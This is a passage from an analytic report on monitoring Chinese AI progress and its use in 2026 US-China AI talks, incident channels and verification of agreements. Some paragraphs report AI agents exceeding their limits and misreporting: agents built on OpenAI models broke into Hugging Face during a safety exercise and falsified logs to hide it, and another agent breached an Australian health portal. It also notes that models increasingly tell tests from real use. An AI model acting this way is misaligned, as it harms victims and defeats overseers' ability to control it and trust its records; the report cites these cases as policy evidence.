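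Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half thought laboratories would keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only 20% expected public release. One predicted that a company would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Twenty opinions are weak evidence, but if that prediction is right, outsiders will be testing weaker models than the one the company keeps. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies use internal models to speed up their own research, so decisions that outsiders can't examine help determine what they release next.

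Laboratories also disclose less about the models they do release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of this fall may have occurred because the team changed its questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Firmer evidence comes from AI21 Labs, which in 2024 disclosed the computation used to train its model but in 2025 did not, even though it was among the three most open companies in the index.

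A company that publishes its models' weights may be secretive about everything else. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, which publish weights, averaged 30 in the transparency index, while the published averages imply that Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged about 40. Companies disclosed least about areas including training data and computing, so outsiders often have to guess the inputs when they estimate how much computation a model took.

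Some laboratories' papers are also getting harder to obtain. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research before publication, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

Even papers that companies publish can be missing from public catalogues. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, the catalogue that Hung used for national totals, so they collected them from the company's website. After dividing credit among authors, they counted 62 papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Adding these would barely change America's share of the world total, but an analyst who relied on the catalogue to identify who does important work would miss one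 of the leading companies.

Published AI research has become easier to check. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, analysed 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Analysts therefore have an increasingly clear view of the work that laboratories are willing to share, which they could easily mistake for a clear view of the whole field.

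The best remedy is to track signs of activity that secrecy doesn't remove, such as hiring, chip purchases and electricity use, and then estimate a range for how much the hidden work might add. Disclosure could narrow that range. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report test scores for their internal models after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, with sensitive details going only to regulators and trusted outsiders. This would help with companies that cooperate or are subject to a disclosure law, but not with a secret state programme.

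### How old is the picture?

Open work also reaches the public late. CSET's 2020 study of Chinese brain-inspired AI used 352 papers with an average publication date of 2016, so the research was typically at least four years old by the time readers saw it. The 850 papers in the 2023 study were more recent, with an average date of 2021.

Catalogues also take time to add new records, which can make output appear to fall in the latest year. A fair comparison uses totals collected equally soon after each year ended. For example, an analyst who saves a copy of the data every March can compare the 2025 total in her March 2026 copy with the 2024 total in her March 2025 copy. Both totals will be incomplete, but probably by a similar amount.

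Some records take years to reflect a scientist's move. ETO's *Country Activity Tracker* lists leading authors under the institution where they earned the most citations. A professor who left Tsinghua for a new institute in Wuhan could stay listed under Tsinghua until her work in Wuhan had earned more citations than her work at Tsinghua, so anyone watching for new research centres would notice the move late.

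Analysts should record several dates for released models as well. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording when a developer announces a model, offers hosted access and publishes the weights, and when a particular kind of user can run it. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 when it announced the model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model, so a small group might download the weights and still be unable to run them. To compare countries, an analyst should also estimate when the developer's own staff first had the model, even if she can only narrow it down to a season.

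### Lost names and unread theses

CSET failed to match 30% of first authors' names to Chinese characters, largely because many characters share the same spelling in Latin letters. Chinese writers commonly use about 7,000 characters, but Mandarin has 1,280 syllables, counting tones. Names in Latin letters usually omit the tones, which reduces the number to about 430. Each spelled syllable stands for about 16 characters on average, so a two-syllable given name could stand for some 270 pairs, although in practice parents choose from fewer characters.

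CSET warns that its workarounds fail especially for less well-known authors, so these losses aren't random. Such authors include the students and junior engineers who may later start a company, which makes the database weakest on the people a warning system most needs to follow.

Wrong matches could also cause trouble in diplomacy. If a database merged two scientists called Li Wei, one at a military university and one at a hospital, it would show a military link that doesn't exist. An official who raised that link in talks would lose credibility with the other side.

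CSET found many English-language papers by Chinese scientists through the bibliographies of their colleagues' Chinese-language work, and those bibliographies are a good place to look for the scientists' original names. When that fails, an analyst can test whether a conclusion depends on guesses about names by doing the important calculations twice, first treating every unmatched author as a new person and then treating them all as people already in the database.

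CSET missed theses because Georgetown's library didn't subscribe to them, not because anyone hid them. The remedy is to pay for access while foreigners can still buy it.

### When people have a reason to look good

Local officials and companies often present their work in the best light, as with Wuhan's projected computing power and DeepSeek's claim to be only two months behind. They can do this without lying. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorised answers.

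Honest scientists also publish results that don't hold up. Coakley and colleagues estimate that outsiders could reproduce 64% of the empirical papers from 2024. The estimate is shaky because it is based on an earlier study in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers with open code and data, and five of 15 with open data only. Even if this optimistic estimate is right, there are many published results that an analyst shouldn't take on trust.

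A review from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence looked better than it was, as Lizka Vaintrob recounts in an overview of national AI progress for the BlueDot blog. In 2021 more than 100 Stanford researchers wrote a major paper on foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many uses. Half a year later the academy released its review, which was of similar length and had almost as many authors. A Google researcher soon found that large sections came from other people's papers. Chinese-language media speculated that the students who drafted the review had faced extreme pressure and very short deadlines.

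Someone who counted only pages and authors would have wrongly treated the two documents as equals. Dismissing the academy after the scandal would also have been a mistake, because it had built a language model comparable to GPT-3.

Rewards can distort a measure without any fraud. If a university pays its staff for papers, or a government pays for patents, people will produce more of them, including ones nobody needs. Vaintrob suggests that such payments may explain part of China's large totals. In data published in 2019, applicants had also filed only 4% of Chinese AI patents in another jurisdiction, compared with 25% to 63% of patents from other countries. Filing abroad costs money, so it suggests that the applicant expects the invention to be worth something. The test is imperfect because a Chinese company may be content with its very large home market.

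Corrections for this kind of inflation also go out of date. Vaintrob's figures date from 2019 to 2023, and the overview concluded that many assessments inflated China's importance. An analyst who kept discounting Chinese research at the same rate would have been badly prepared for DeepSeek. Analysts are safer preferring measures that are hard to fake, such as patents filed abroad and tests the developer has never seen, and checking every year whether the more easily faked ones still agree with them.

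Penalties can distort measures too. In October 2026 China proposed export restrictions on core technology for certain models with at least two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. If the final rules keep these thresholds, a company might stop at 1.9 trillion parameters or stay out of the rankings to avoid the restrictions. Foreign analysts who use the same measures would then see an apparent levelling off in Chinese AI.

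### The theory inside a list of signs

A list of indicators works only if progress takes a route its designers had in mind. CSET's 2022 list leaned heavily towards brain research, and the 2023 study had a similar bias. The study included language models and image generators in one of its twelve topics but said they were not a specific focus, several months after ChatGPT had made them the centre of the industry.

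Near the end of its study, CSET admitted that modelling human cognition might not be the quickest or most likely path to general AI. It was right to say so, but the caveat doesn't change which papers the searches return.

A better approach would be to have people who disagree write separate lists of signs to watch for. One might expect progress from larger language models, another from robots and a third from brain research. Analysts would give each list a fixed share of their time, and after a year they could check which had led to the earliest useful alerts. They should also watch for signs that matter under most theories, such as large purchases of chips. Chip purchases are a useful sign only if progress needs a lot of computing power, so analysts could still miss a small team with a new method that needs little.

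### What is one warning sign worth?

A sign can be real and still leave the feared event unlikely. In the following example, all the numbers are invented. An analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a country has a secret national AI programme. She watches for one sign, that leading researchers stop publishing, and believes it appears in 60% of cases with such a programme and 15% of cases without one. In 1,000 cases of this kind, she would expect:

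| | Researchers stop publishing | They keep publishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret programme | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No secret programme | 142.5 | 807.5 | 950 |
| Chance of a programme | 30 ÷ 172.5 = about 17% | 20 ÷ 827.5 = about 2.4% | 5% |

Researchers are four times as likely to stop publishing when there is a programme as when there isn't. If they stop, the chance of a programme more than triples, which is a good reason to look harder. But about five in six such alarms are false, so a government that accused its rival on this evidence alone would usually be wrong.

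If the researchers keep publishing, the chance of a secret programme falls by about half. The analyst still can't tell her minister that there is nothing to worry about, because in 20 of the 50 secret programmes the researchers never stop publishing.

The result also depends heavily on her starting estimate. A colleague who began at 1% would reach only 4% after seeing the sign, and one who began at 20% would reach 50%. These two colleagues may think they disagree about the missing researchers when they actually disagree about the rival's intentions. Asking each for a starting number would make this obvious.

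She can at least check the 15% by counting how often leading researchers go quiet in countries and fields where nobody suspects a secret programme. Researchers can go quiet for many innocent reasons. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers at leading AI conferences declined after 2020, and suggests that companies were cutting costs and moving to preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. If ordinary commercial secrecy raised the 15% to 40%, researchers going quiet would raise the chance of a secret programme from 5% to only about 7%. This sign is probably becoming less useful as companies publish less.

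The 60% is much harder to check, because analysts have few confirmed secret programmes to learn from. It could also fall if a government found out what foreigners were watching. CSET published its list, which includes the disappearance of an important researcher, so a careful government could tell its scientists to keep publishing harmless papers. If the sign then appeared in only 20% of cases where a programme existed, seeing it would raise the chance of a programme from 5% to less than 7%, and not seeing it would lower that chance only to 4.7%.

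A second sign with the same 60% and 15% rates would raise the chance from 17% to about 46%, but only if it is independent of the first. If the second sign is that specialists are gathering in one place, a start-up that hires ten professors and forbids them to publish would produce both signs, and an analyst who treated them as independent would count one event twice.

### What does good practice look like?

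Hannas and colleagues wrote that general AI research had "likely" returned to Xiamen. One reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%, so an analyst should give a number, explain it, and say what would change her mind. She can later score each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a 17% forecast scores 0.03 and a 90% forecast scores 0.81. She may never learn whether a secret programme existed, so she should practise on questions with clear answers, such as whether an institute will open within a year.

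She should also write down rival explanations before choosing one, as events in 2026 show. In the spring, Alibaba and Z.ai kept new frontier models closed, which ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed to their need for money. In early July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government was considering limits on foreign access.

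On 17 July, Xi Jinping gave a speech that called for encouraging open source and then, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, for security and control. Some observers took the call for open source as settling the matter. On 3 August, the state-run Global Times reported that Alibaba would publish the weights of its most powerful model the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). By November, Alibaba had released its newest flagship model without weights.

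Anyone who announced a trend after one of these events would soon have had to retract it. Companies may be closing models to earn money, to prevent misuse or to satisfy officials, and an analyst can look for the different patterns these explanations predict. If money is the main reason, companies should be closing the models that customers will pay for, regardless of the new rules. If official pressure matters more, they should be treating models just above the proposed export thresholds differently from those just below.

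Several data sources are better than one only if they are independent. ETO's tracker takes its publication data from the same merged collection of papers that CSET's analysts use, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. News reports can also share a source. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) takes its details of the export proposal from AP, the South China Morning Post and Reuters. All three were covering the same draft, so having three reports doesn't make the final rules any more certain.

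CSET advises analysts to keep their findings open to revision and never to present one measure as showing who is winning an AI race. It accepts that analysts must occasionally hide how they collected data, to avoid losing access to a source, but says they should rarely need to hide their methods of analysis, which others can then check for mistakes.

Analysts also have to publish the corrections. ETO lets users report errors in individual data points and keeps a public log of major changes, including large data updates in November 2023 and October 2025. The log does not show how much any country's totals changed. A more useful entry would include the old figure, the new one, and any earlier conclusion that no longer holds.

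## How can monitoring help states prepare and conduct talks on AI?

Open-source monitoring can help diplomats preparing for talks on AI work out what the other side believes, what to put on the agenda, whom to approach and which evidence to bring. However, the evidence that it could help is much stronger than the evidence that it already has, and the 2026 talks between the United States and China are the best case for examining that gap.

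### Correcting a false picture

Hannas and colleagues worry that Americans will take China's boasts literally, with pundits treating Beijing's goal for 2030 as current progress and Washington starting a crash programme to stay ahead. They point to the "missile gap" of the 1950s and 1960s, when Americans feared a Soviet lead that did not exist, and argue that accurate figures would make such an overreaction less likely.

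Their own 2022 study used real quotations, but its picture of Chinese views on general AI later needed correcting. They collected statements by Chinese experts and argued that China's research establishment welcomed general AI. Huang Tiejun of Peking University had called artificial superintelligence an "evolutionary trend" and said that human limitations should not restrict innovation. They also cited a survey of researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. The median Chinese respondent expected human-level machine intelligence in 28 years, and the median American in 76.

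Someone who expects a technology soon may still worry about it. In March 2024 Huang signed a statement in Beijing with Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, calling for red lines in AI development. The signatories wanted no AI system to copy or improve itself without human approval, or to help people build weapons of mass destruction. A diplomat who had prepared only from the 2022 quotations would have expected much less interest in such limits.

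Huang may have changed his mind or held both views all along. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a prominent advocate of AI safety, also supported general AI because he thought some general ability could make a system more robust. Analysts should therefore record a scientist's view on each question separately instead of classifying the scientist as for or against.

Officials can also misjudge the size of the American lead. In October 2026 newspapers reported that the best Chinese models trailed by 3%, while CAISI's tests had put two of them six to eight months behind. The perceived size of the lead affects whether talks look worthwhile. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve AI talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But in VOA's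 *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

Both can be right. A president might consider talks too risky if he believed the 3% figure, or unnecessary if he imagined a lead of five years.

### Finding shared concerns

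Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, explains Chinese AI safety work to foreigners. Since October 2023 it has published *State of AI Safety in China*, a series of English-language reports on technical research, government rules, company practice and the views of leading experts. The 2025 edition found that Chinese scientists were publishing more than twice as many technical safety papers a month as a year earlier. A diplomat who wants to propose a workshop on models that deceive their testers, for example, can use these reports to see who in China works on the problem.

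Concordia also promotes international cooperation and has to operate in China, so it has reasons to stress common ground and to be careful when it writes about the government. Its account of what officials want is harder to check than its account of the research, which readers can compare with the papers.

Hannas and colleagues note that the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". A plan for AI 安全 may be about accidents, hackers or politically sensitive content, and an American who sees only the translation "AI safety" could bring the wrong specialists to talks.

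Comparing rules helps negotiators turn a vague common interest into a practical question. The United States and China, for example, both have rules on reporting incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents give most network operators four hours to report a serious one. The two sets of rules cover different events, but negotiators who compared them would see that they need to discuss deadlines.

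### Finding people who can open a channel

In its 2023 study of 850 Chinese papers, CSET profiled ten scientists who had each written at least seven of them. One was Yang Yaodong, who worked for Huawei in Britain and taught at King's College London before moving to Peking University. CSET says it welcomes contact with Chinese researchers working on advanced AI. It wants analysts to record and rank foreign links like Yang's, and governments to encourage such links, as a basis for outreach on concerns including AI safety.

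Three of the ten (Yang, Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi) signed the Beijing statement eight months later, so the list included people willing to discuss safety with foreigners. There is no sign that the organisers used the list, and they had little need to, because Huang and Zeng were already well known. Monitoring should be more useful when it finds younger researchers, but databases lose their names most often.

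Records of foreign affiliations also need checking. Authors in the study claimed an affiliation with the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) 28 times, and with any other foreign institution at most six times. The UCLA figure mostly reflects Zhu Songchun's years there before he moved to Beijing, so an organiser would need to find out whether his former colleagues are still in touch with him.

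States can also use the same data to identify a possible meeting place. Australian and Singaporean affiliations each appear on 11 of the papers, and the National University of Singapore has six claims. A Chinese scientist who fears that American contacts will cause trouble at home might find it easier to attend a workshop in Singapore.

### Bringing evidence to the table

Suppose an American official learns from an intercepted message that a Chinese laboratory is building a large computing centre. She can't show the message to her Chinese counterpart. If analysts find public records of the land sale, the power permit and the tender for servers, she can show him those instead. Chinese-language records are especially useful because he can look them up himself.

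She still has to be careful about which document she raises and when. If she raises an obscure tender a week after a closed meeting about it, the Chinese side may guess that somebody at the meeting talked.

Public evidence does not always persuade. In the September 2026 argument over distillation, the most precise public figures came from Anthropic, but only Anthropic holds the full records, so a neutral reader had no good way to judge between those figures and Beijing's denial.

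The attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face was a better basis for discussion. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the site in July 2026 during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on it, so an American official could discuss the case with Chinese officials without revealing a secret source. The Chinese officials had little reason to suspect propaganda, because the story embarrassed an American company.

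### Can one programme both compete and cooperate?

In 2022, Hannas and colleagues at CSET argued for monitoring to support both competition and cooperation. They wanted the United States to know if China is about to gain a decisive advantage, American companies to hear early about Chinese advances, and the authorities to learn of technology transfers that harm American interests. They also wanted monitoring to support cooperation on AI safety and on uses of AI such as tracing the causes of climate change and protecting endangered species.

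In 2023 CSET also urged both countries to accept the value of seeing each other's research. Scientists need to publish so that others can catch poor or fake work, and a country that wants foreign partners should let them see its research in return. If governments hide their science, CSET expects rivals to turn to spying, which would make research even more secretive.

But they do not trust China to keep promises. In 2022 they saw little chance that Beijing would allow direct safety inspections of its AI infrastructure, and in 2023 they warned against unilateral restrictions and unverifiable agreements. These views are compatible, because someone who distrusts a rival has more reason to want information about it, and good information may allow her to accept an agreement that she would otherwise reject.

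The main difficulty is that the same database entry could lead to an invitation or an investigation, and the scientist has no way of knowing which to expect. Wang Feiyue, another of the ten scientists CSET profiled, has long experience abroad, which makes him a promising contact. He also holds a senior post at the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military institution, which would interest a security officer. Under the 2022 proposal, analysts would pass harmful transactions to the authorities for legal action. A year later, CSET wanted to encourage scientists with ties to both countries.

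The China Initiative gave Chinese scientists reason to fear the second. Staff at an American laboratory may likewise wonder whether a Chinese science diplomat on a friendly visit is looking for investments.

There is a good case for collecting information once for both competition and cooperation. Hannas and colleagues argue that reading Chinese sources is the hard part, and it would be wasteful to pay two teams of linguists to read the same papers. Two teams might also give negotiators and security officials conflicting figures. One programme can probably supply both groups with facts about institutions, topics and computing power.

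A monitoring office that refers people to investigators should not also manage scientific outreach. A government could give the outreach to a separate body, such as a university or a national academy, and forbid it to pass on what it learns from its contacts. Scientists would still run some risk, because investigators could read anything public, but talking to the outreach body would not add to that risk.

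Funding could also push a joint programme towards competition. Hannas and colleagues wrote that topics related to China attract the most attention and are therefore more likely to get funding. A programme whose budget depends on alarm about China has a reason to write more about threats than about possible partners.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who had earlier co-written CSET's proposal for a national open-source centre, co-led the American delegation. The American side raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology. The two sides issued no joint statement.

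Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In 2026 AI returned to the agenda through economic diplomacy. At the Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi planned new government bodies for trade and investment. In September the US and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations and had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the exchange, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue begins"). The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva, although UDN calls this their first AI dialogue.

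Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The Greek news site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the channel had no start date, and that the announcement did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

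The United States and China did not quite agree on a name for AI either. The White House said both leaders would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI. Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Anyone who monitors American policy by keyword now has to search for "SI" as well as "AI".

In the weeks before the November talks, both sides described publicly what they wanted. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in the November AI dialogue?"), listed three aims:

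- a shared way to classify risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control;
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report;
- a larger role for China and other countries in discussions about AI.

Bessent's list partly overlapped with this one. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command, and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both lists included incident reports, so that looked like the easiest place to make progress. Testing also had some support in the Chinese press. In an opinion article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue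 discuss next?"), Abiri (2026) proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

Anyone could have made this comparison from public sources, and it would have been useful preparation. But the Chinese list came from an unnamed person through a state-linked account, so it may have been partly meant to shape expectations.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That statement is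 broader and does not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, although in September he had been reluctant to add any. He gave no details of what they would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

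UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that round took place and, if so, whether the officials settled any of these questions.

The one visible contribution of public evidence to this process was to give experts an example. When discussing the incident channel, they repeatedly cited OpenAI's runaway agents, which they knew about because companies and governments had disclosed what happened. The disclosures may also have helped persuade Trump and Xi to create the channel, but neither has said so. There is even less evidence that systematic monitoring contributed. CSET's publications explain how monitoring could prepare officials for talks, but in their statements, the governments do not credit it with any part of the agreements. Chhabra's role in Geneva shows that an advocate of monitoring was present, but not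 that monitoring influenced the talks.

### Which incidents would trigger a notice?

If AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack, according to Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times. An incident channel should solve this problem, but it will be useful only if both sides know when to use it. Experts who spoke to VOA and AFP suggested several kinds of incident, and outsiders could detect some of them much more easily than others.

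| Possible incident | Who raised it | What outsiders would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into websites in either country | Paul Triolo, DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group | The intrusion, if the victim reports it |
| An accidental AI cyberattack shuts down a hospital | Kyle Chan, Brookings | The shutdown, but not its cause |
| A system behaves unexpectedly during research | Melanie Sisson, Brookings | Nothing, unless the developer reports it |
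| An incident affects nuclear command systems | Melanie Sisson | Probably nothing |
| Someone steals a model | Stephen Wu, Carthage Capital | Probably nothing until somebody uses it |

Public monitoring can't replace reports from the companies involved. Triolo argues that both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. They would also need technical staff to handle the notices. Sisson adds that an incident involving nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly, which implies at least two levels of urgency.

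Speed will be a problem even with good domestic rules. The Hugging Face attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have known about the attack for days while Washington did not know that an American system was responsible.

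The two governments should therefore allow early and incomplete notices. In a first message, a government could report only that a hospital had lost its systems and ask whether the other side knew of an AI agent that might be involved. If officials had to establish the cause before sending anything, they couldn't use the channel when they most needed it.

Monitoring can help modestly when governments notify each other of AI incidents. An analyst who sees reports of an outage can prompt her government to ask the other government about it through their notification channel. She can also compare publicly reported incidents with the notices her government has received and point out any that are missing. A missing notice is weak evidence of bad faith, because the other government may not know what happened either.

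Concerns about secrecy could still discourage reporting. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival depends on how well both sides protect sensitive information. A company might hide an incident if it expected a foreign competitor to learn how its system worked. One answer is to require only a short notice at first, with the time, the type of system and the known harm, and leave technical details for later.

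### What governments learn by talking

McGuire doubts that current relations allow much more than the September summit produced. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure, a step that makes them less likely to misread each other.

Talks can also reveal things about the other side that documents do not. In Geneva, the Foreign Ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese delegation, which would make sense if Beijing saw the meeting as mainly about diplomacy rather than technical risk. China also aimed to define "serious loss of control", so American analysts know to look for such terms in Chinese plans and standards.

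Exchanging testing methods would be even more valuable. If Chinese officials explained how they tested a model for dangerous skills, American analysts could better judge how much to trust a Chinese safety certificate. The two sides could share how they design and score tests while keeping the questions secret.

Delegates' statements need the same scrutiny as any other evidence. Delegates may be poorly informed, or may say what their government wants foreigners to believe. An analyst can record their claims about new rules or safety work and check later whether documents, budgets and papers support them.

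### Assessments that countries make together

A dialogue between two powers leaves out other countries that face the same risks. Australia, for example, is not part of the US-China channel, but an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. In November 2026 China and Australia agreed to set up their own dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* ("China and Australia set up AI dialogue mechanism").

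Countries can also have their experts assess the evidence together. The best-known attempt is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel. The report reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work.

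The report tracks a technology rather than a rival. It does not rank countries or estimate what a particular laboratory is hiding, so it can't replace national monitoring. Its advantage is that neither the American nor the Chinese government owns it. It notes, for example, that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use. A Chinese official could raise that finding in a discussion of testing without appearing to accuse American companies.

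The United Nations has set up a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved its 40 members, including two from the United States and two from China. All members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. The panel's job is to summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy.

The main weakness of both projects is their lack of American support. The United States declined to back the 2026 safety report and was one of two countries that voted against the membership of the UN panel. The Trump administration opposes what the president calls "globalist regulation". China, by contrast, wants more countries involved because they share the risks and, presumably, because a wider forum would weaken American control of the agenda.

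American and Chinese negotiators can use this work without endorsing the institutions behind it. The Chinese side wants a common classification of risks, and the safety report already sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Negotiators could start with the first two categories and list a known incident under each. OpenAI's runaway agents would be an obvious first example of a malfunction.

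## Can public sources help check whether an agreement is kept?

States can reassure each other long before they agree on any limits by using confidence-building measures, most of which are voluntary. These measures became popular during the Cold War and include direct telephone lines between governments and invitations to watch military exercises that might otherwise look like preparations for war.

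*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and a research group at Berkeley held to find measures suited to AI. The measures listed include hotlines, incident sharing, joint exercises and published reports on what a model can do. Governments can agree on such measures faster than on a treaty and with less risk to their reputation, but they can also abandon them easily. In February 2023, for example, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused to take a hotline call from the American defence secretary.

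### Testing a declaration

A declaration gives outsiders far more to check than a hotline does. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) sketch how declarations might begin. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. In their staged plan, the United States and China would first make limited declarations about AI hardware and research. Later, they would confidentially tell each other every year where their data centres are and how much capacity they have.

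Suppose China declares 40 large data centres. American analysts could look up each one in satellite images, land records and power permits, and estimate its capacity from its cooling and electricity supply. If China declared 60 megawatts at a site with cooling for 200, an American official could ask about the difference. She could also ask about a large site that appears in a tender but not on the list. Either discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as room for expansion or a cancelled project.

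Economists have tested official Chinese growth figures in a similar way, by comparing them with energy consumption. They found discrepancies that suggested exaggeration, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) recount in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Such a discrepancy is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove the figure false, because an economy that shifts from steel to services can grow faster than its energy use.

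Incident reports are harder to check than data centres. Volunteers and researchers run public databases of AI incidents, and a government could compare a rival's reports with them. But Shoker and colleagues note that in April 2023 these databases mainly contained journalists' investigations. A country where journalists can't report freely would therefore seem to have fewer incidents, and incomplete reports from its government would look more complete than they were.

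Reports on a model's abilities are even harder to check. Developers often describe the model as it was before the final safety training, while the public can only use the later version, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. Shoker and colleagues add that rival states may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do.

### What nuclear inspectors missed

A declaration can be accurate and still leave something out. If China declared 40 data centres and analysts confirmed them all, they would still know little about whether it had undeclared ones.

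Nuclear inspectors had the same problem, and Baker (2023) describes their system in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they declare all the nuclear material on their territory. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and install surveillance equipment. To find secret facilities, they depend on tips from national intelligence agencies and on their own limited information.

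The original nuclear inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments responded by greatly strengthening the system. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest systems that states have widely adopted since. This is encouraging, but the record would not include a breach that nobody detected.

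Iraq is a case of inspectors missing a breach, but Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, is a better example of what public information can find. The Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial satellite images to show maintenance and possible expansion there, including new tunnelling and drilling. Wasil and colleagues cite this work as a demonstration of what outsiders can do, and it is impressive. But the images didn't establish a breach, because they couldn't show what the tunnels would be used for and because the treaty that would ban all nuclear tests has never entered into force.

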